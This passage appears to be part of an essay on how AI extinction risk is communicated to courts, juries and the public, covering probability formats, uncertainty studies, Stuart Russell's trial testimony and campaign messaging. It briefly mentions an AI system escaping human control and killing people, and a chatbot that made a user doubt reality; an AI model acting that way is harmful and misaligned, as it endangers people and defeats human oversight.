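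Comparisons with familiar risks can help too. Kunreuther and his colleagues found that people could distinguish between very small risks when given detailed comparisons with car accidents. But a comparison can convey more than the size of a risk. Axios compares a 10% chance of doom to a dangerous plane, which shows that the risk is large but also suggests that the figure comes from engineering tests and that people can refuse to board.

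Coin tosses would be a more neutral comparison. The AI experts' 3% is about the chance of tossing five heads in a row, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is about the chance of tossing eight. The communicator would still have to explain that the odds of a coin toss are known, whereas these estimates of AI risk are judgments.

Apparently nobody has tested whether any of these methods gives people a more accurate understanding of AI risk. The closest evidence is the survey in which college graduates' median estimate fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. It shows that the format affects people's estimates, but it doesn't establish which format is best.

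### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Experts may leave out their uncertainty because they fear that people will stop trusting them. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In one, 1,122 people read about British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". They then rated their trust from 1 to 7:

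| What people saw | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| A single figure | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The figure and a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The figure and a verbal caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Verbal caveats about uncertainty lowered trust in a number significantly, but numerical ranges did not. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled four experiments, verbal caveats reduced trust by 0.55 standard deviations and ranges by 0.15. A range had no detectable effect on trust among 1,531 readers of a real BBC News article. Calling a figure "estimated" didn't make people think it was uncertain, so "an estimated 3%" is not an adequate warning.

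Those experiments concerned facts about the past or present, which people might treat differently from forecasts. To test this, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) gave 2,309 people in Britain figures for either current or predicted COVID-19 deaths. Ranges did little harm to trust in either case, but Kerr's team cites another study in which a range for future COVID-19 deaths reduced trust in scientists in general.

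Admitting uncertainty early may also protect trust when estimates change. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment in which people learned that COVID-19 vaccines worked less well than a government representative had said. Trust fell less among those who had first heard a message that expressed uncertainty. AI forecasters could benefit in the same way, since they will probably have to revise their estimates.

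AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* relays the 2020 findings to people interested in AI risk and concludes that it is fine to express uncertainty numerically to the public. That seems sensible, but applying it to AI risk is an extrapolation, because the unemployment range extended only about 5% either side of the central figure, whereas the AI experts' median for extinction is eight times the superforecasters'. People may not notice such a difference in width. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the unemployment range, people's ratings of how uncertain the number was did not change significantly. A communicator should therefore state explicitly that informed groups disagree by a factor of eight.

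Hearing two sides of an argument doesn't necessarily make people less certain. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that after Nate Soares's talk at Harvard, which included counterarguments, the share of attendees who were very or completely confident in their estimates rose from 17% to 28%. Confidence rose most among people who had known little about the subject. The survey didn't ask whether attendees had learned how much experts disagree.

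### Converting Stuart Russell's figure

Stuart Russell's estimate in the Musk case shows how much wording can matter. Local News Matters reports that OpenAI's lawyer described it as a risk of 1 to 3 percent each year over ten years. This is an opponent's summary, and it leaves unclear whether the risk was of human extinction alone and whether the figure assumed that someone would build AGI.

Russell sounded more guarded in pretrial testimony. When asked for a reliable percentage, he called it "very difficult", according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, and he described another person's 25% as a best guess. The yearly figure might be a conversion of other people's estimates, since a 10% to 25% risk over ten years is about 1% to 2.8% a year, but this is speculation.

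If the risk is r in each year that we reach without a catastrophe, the risk over n years is

$$1-(1-r)^n$$

A risk of 1% a year adds up to 9.6% over ten years (1 − 0.99¹⁰), and a risk of 3% a year adds up to 26% (1 − 0.97¹⁰). Adding the yearly risks together would give 10% and 30%, which is slightly too high because a catastrophe that ends humanity can happen only once.

The calculation is correct only if the risk stays the same every year. Suppose there is a 90% chance that advanced AI is harmless and a 10% chance that it carries a 20% risk of catastrophe each year. The risk in the first year is 2%. But each safe year is evidence that AI is harmless, so the ten-year risk is about 9%, half the 18% that a constant 2% annual risk would produce. If AI systems became more dangerous each year, the ten-year risk would be higher than 18%.

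With a constant risk, all these descriptions are equivalent:

| Wording | At 1% a year | At 3% a year | How it may strike a juror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe each year | 1% | 3% | Small, and easy to put off |
| Chance within ten years | 9.6% | 26% | Too large to ignore |
| Chance of ten years without one | 90% | 74% | Fairly reassuring |
| Catastrophes in 1,000 possible futures, within ten years | 96 | 263 | Easy to picture |

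The last column lists predictions from research on seat belts, gambles and DNA evidence. No one has tested these wordings on jurors. According to the probability-weighting curve for losses, the ten-year figure would count for about four times as much in a choice as the yearly one, even though both describe the same forecast.

Fortune (2026) reports that Russell has also compared the AI race to Russian roulette. One pull of the trigger with a single bullet in a six-chamber revolver carries a risk of about 17%, which is within the ten-year range but at least five times the yearly figure. The image of a loaded gun is also frightening whatever the odds.

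An expert should give the risk for both one year and ten years, so that neither side's lawyer can choose the more convenient figure. She should also explain where the numbers come from. She might say, "If the risk were 1% to 3% in each of the next ten years, the risk over the whole period would be about 10% to 26%. This is my judgment, not a rate measured from past cases, and other experts give much lower and much higher figures."

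She should also separate how large the risk is from how much risk is acceptable. Russell testified that humanity would accept a risk closer to 1 in 100 million a year, which is a million times smaller than 1%. A juror could agree with him about what is acceptable and still doubt that the risk is anywhere near 1%.

### What moves people to act

An accurate message achieves little politically if nobody acts on it, so campaigners also need messages that prompt action. In the 2025 paper that CFG published with its partners, Philip Trippenbach and three co-authors tested which messages might do this by surveying 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The survey covered 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

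Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling. The aim was to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

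This method makes people choose between messages, so they can't call every one compelling. But it only ranks the messages. A message could come last and still persuade many people to sign a petition, which the survey didn't test. The survey also didn't measure how likely people thought any harm was, so it can't show whether the top-ranked messages left them better informed.

Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about a theme. One mental health message, about a chatbot that was a good therapist until it made the user doubt what was real, did badly enough to pull down the theme's average. Without it, people chose mental health messages as best and worst about equally often. Wording may also have hurt the results for the existential risk messages, although they did poorly with most groups.

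Trippenbach and his co-authors work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, including the Seismic Foundation and the agency Blue State. They take the danger of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want it to come last. But the result supports their recommended strategy of campaigning on everyday harms and using the resulting pressure to win rules that also reduce catastrophic risks.

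They suggest that extinction messages fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers unrelated to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. The first explanation also relies on terror management theory, which did badly in a large replication. They discuss a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which drew public attention to nuclear war. They explain its success by noting that viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. If that explains the film's effect, warnings about AI catastrophe could become more effective after a real AI incident, as they seemed to in Engagious' focus groups.

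The survey also took place almost a year before Jacob Coxon's post reached a huge audience. Axios reports that Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, then arranged a briefing for senators on AI's dangers. This surge of attention makes it harder to argue that the public will never engage with the risk of extinction, though it doesn't amount to a lasting movement.

### Using availability on purpose

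The most contentious advice in the CFG paper is to use the availability heuristic deliberately. The paper discusses Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot. It accepts that people who hear his story may think such deaths are more common than they are, yet it recommends telling stories of present harms "regardless of how common they may be". Online searches for "AI regulation" rose when newspapers covered suicides linked to AI in August 2025. They had barely risen after earlier warnings about extinction. Searches are a weak measure of support, though, since people who oppose regulation also look it up.

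One objection is that this strategy gains attention by giving people a false belief. A parent who concludes that chatbots kill thousands of children a year might support banning a service that helps far more teenagers than it harms. If she later learns that such deaths are rare, she may distrust the next warning, even an accurate one. She would also learn nothing from the story about how likely human extinction is.

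Campaigners can reply that nobody can pay attention to every problem, so someone has to choose which examples people hear about. They can also say that telling a true story isn't lying, and that one preventable death may be reason enough to require safety tests. These are good reasons for choosing a particular story, but they don't justify leaving people with a false idea of how often such deaths happen. A campaigner could tell the story and add how common they are, or say that nobody knows. It isn't known how much less attention the story would get with that extra sentence, but the same kind of survey could measure it.

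Campaigners can also mislead people about their purpose. Trippenbach and his co-authors hope that concern about suicides will lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, which could also help prevent a catastrophe. A voter who wants to protect children gets what she wanted if those measures protect them, but she has been misled if campaigners reject a cheaper and equally effective way to do it without telling her their reason, which is that it wouldn't reduce the risk of extinction. Trippenbach and his co-authors also concede that the strategy could fail if legislators restrict children's access to chatbots and do nothing more.

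### Advice for courts

An expert report should begin with the legal element the risk is supposed to prove. Judge Gonzalez Rogers acknowledged that AI carried risks but said Musk's trial wasn't about them, NTD reports. Even the testimony Russell was allowed to give didn't by itself show that OpenAI had broken a specific commitment, according to eWeek. In a negligence case, the expert should estimate the chance of the kind of accident that happened and how much the missing precaution would have reduced it. A general probability of human extinction is not a substitute for either estimate. This advice follows from the rules on relevance, and the Musk ruling is an example of how a judge may apply them.

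The report should also state its method and its likely error. In its motion to exclude Russell, OpenAI called his views "speculative" and "alarmist", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. An expert can prepare for that attack by explaining how she reached her figure, what evidence would change it and how far other experts' estimates differ. She can't give an error rate for extinction forecasts, but she can report how well forecasters have predicted AI progress so far.

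Such candour may persuade the judge to exclude the number. That is acceptable if the aim is accuracy, because the expert may still be able to explain how a catastrophe could happen. Candour may also help her survive a challenge, but this is an inference from the case law on experts, and no court has yet tested it with a forecast of AI extinction.

### Advice for juries

If the testimony is admitted, the expert should explain the causal steps to jurors, such as how an AI system would escape control, why people couldn't stop it and how it would kill them. She should say how likely each step is, or that she doesn't know. Otherwise jurors may mistake a detailed story for a likely one. She should also mention other ways a catastrophe could happen, so that jurors don't reject the whole risk because one story has a weak point.

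The opposing expert should discuss the same steps. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, many doubts were about the last step, because killing people in remote places would be so difficult. Jurors can evaluate that disagreement more easily than a dispute between two percentages. Both experts should also use the same event, time period and denominator, so that jurors don't mistake a difference in format for a difference of opinion.

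The judge should tell jurors what they may use the figure for, and why. For instance, they might use it to decide whether a company should have run a safety test, but not to punish the company for frightening people. All this advice is inferred from research on other subjects, including experiments on stories and limiting instructions. The most direct evidence on counterarguments comes from the AI Impacts polls, which didn't assign the counterarguments at random. A mock trial could test the advice by giving every jury the same forecast and varying whether the experts explained the steps.

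### Advice for the public

Journalists and officials should separate harms that AI has already caused from forecasts. Russell mentioned both on the stand, according to SecurityWeek. Researchers can look for documented cases of harms such as discrimination and misinformation, but the threat to humanity he described is a prediction. If a newspaper lists them together, readers may believe the prediction because the other harms are real, or doubt the real harms because the prediction sounds far-fetched.

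Communicators can still include forecasts of AI catastrophe if they label them separately from present harms. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, brief exposure to headlines about AI catastrophe didn't reduce concern about present harms. Nobody has tested whether labelling harms and forecasts separately makes people's beliefs more accurate.

Communicators should also disclose how much experts disagree. A newspaper could write, "In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert estimated a 30 in 1,000 chance that AI would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100. The median superforecaster estimated about 4 in 1,000. Neither figure comes from past cases." Readers would learn who made each estimate, what event it refers to and how far the groups differ. The research on climate reports and numerical ranges supports this approach only by analogy.

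Some campaigners may dislike that wording because experts' estimates can be lower than what people already believe, as they were for many participants in the AI Impacts polls. But that wouldn't be a reason to leave the figure out if the goal is for the public to have accurate beliefs.

Readers should also know what a speaker stands to gain. Axios reports that Evan Hubinger's warning came when Anthropic was expected to go public within weeks, and that many people saw the warning as either a blunder or fear marketing. Disclosing his connection to Anthropic would let readers consider his motive and expertise together, though it wouldn't show whether he was right.

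Before a newspaper or government agency publishes an estimate, it could show the wording to a few dozen people and ask them to explain it in their own words. If many of them think that experts expect everyone to die, or that experts have ruled it out, the wording needs to change.
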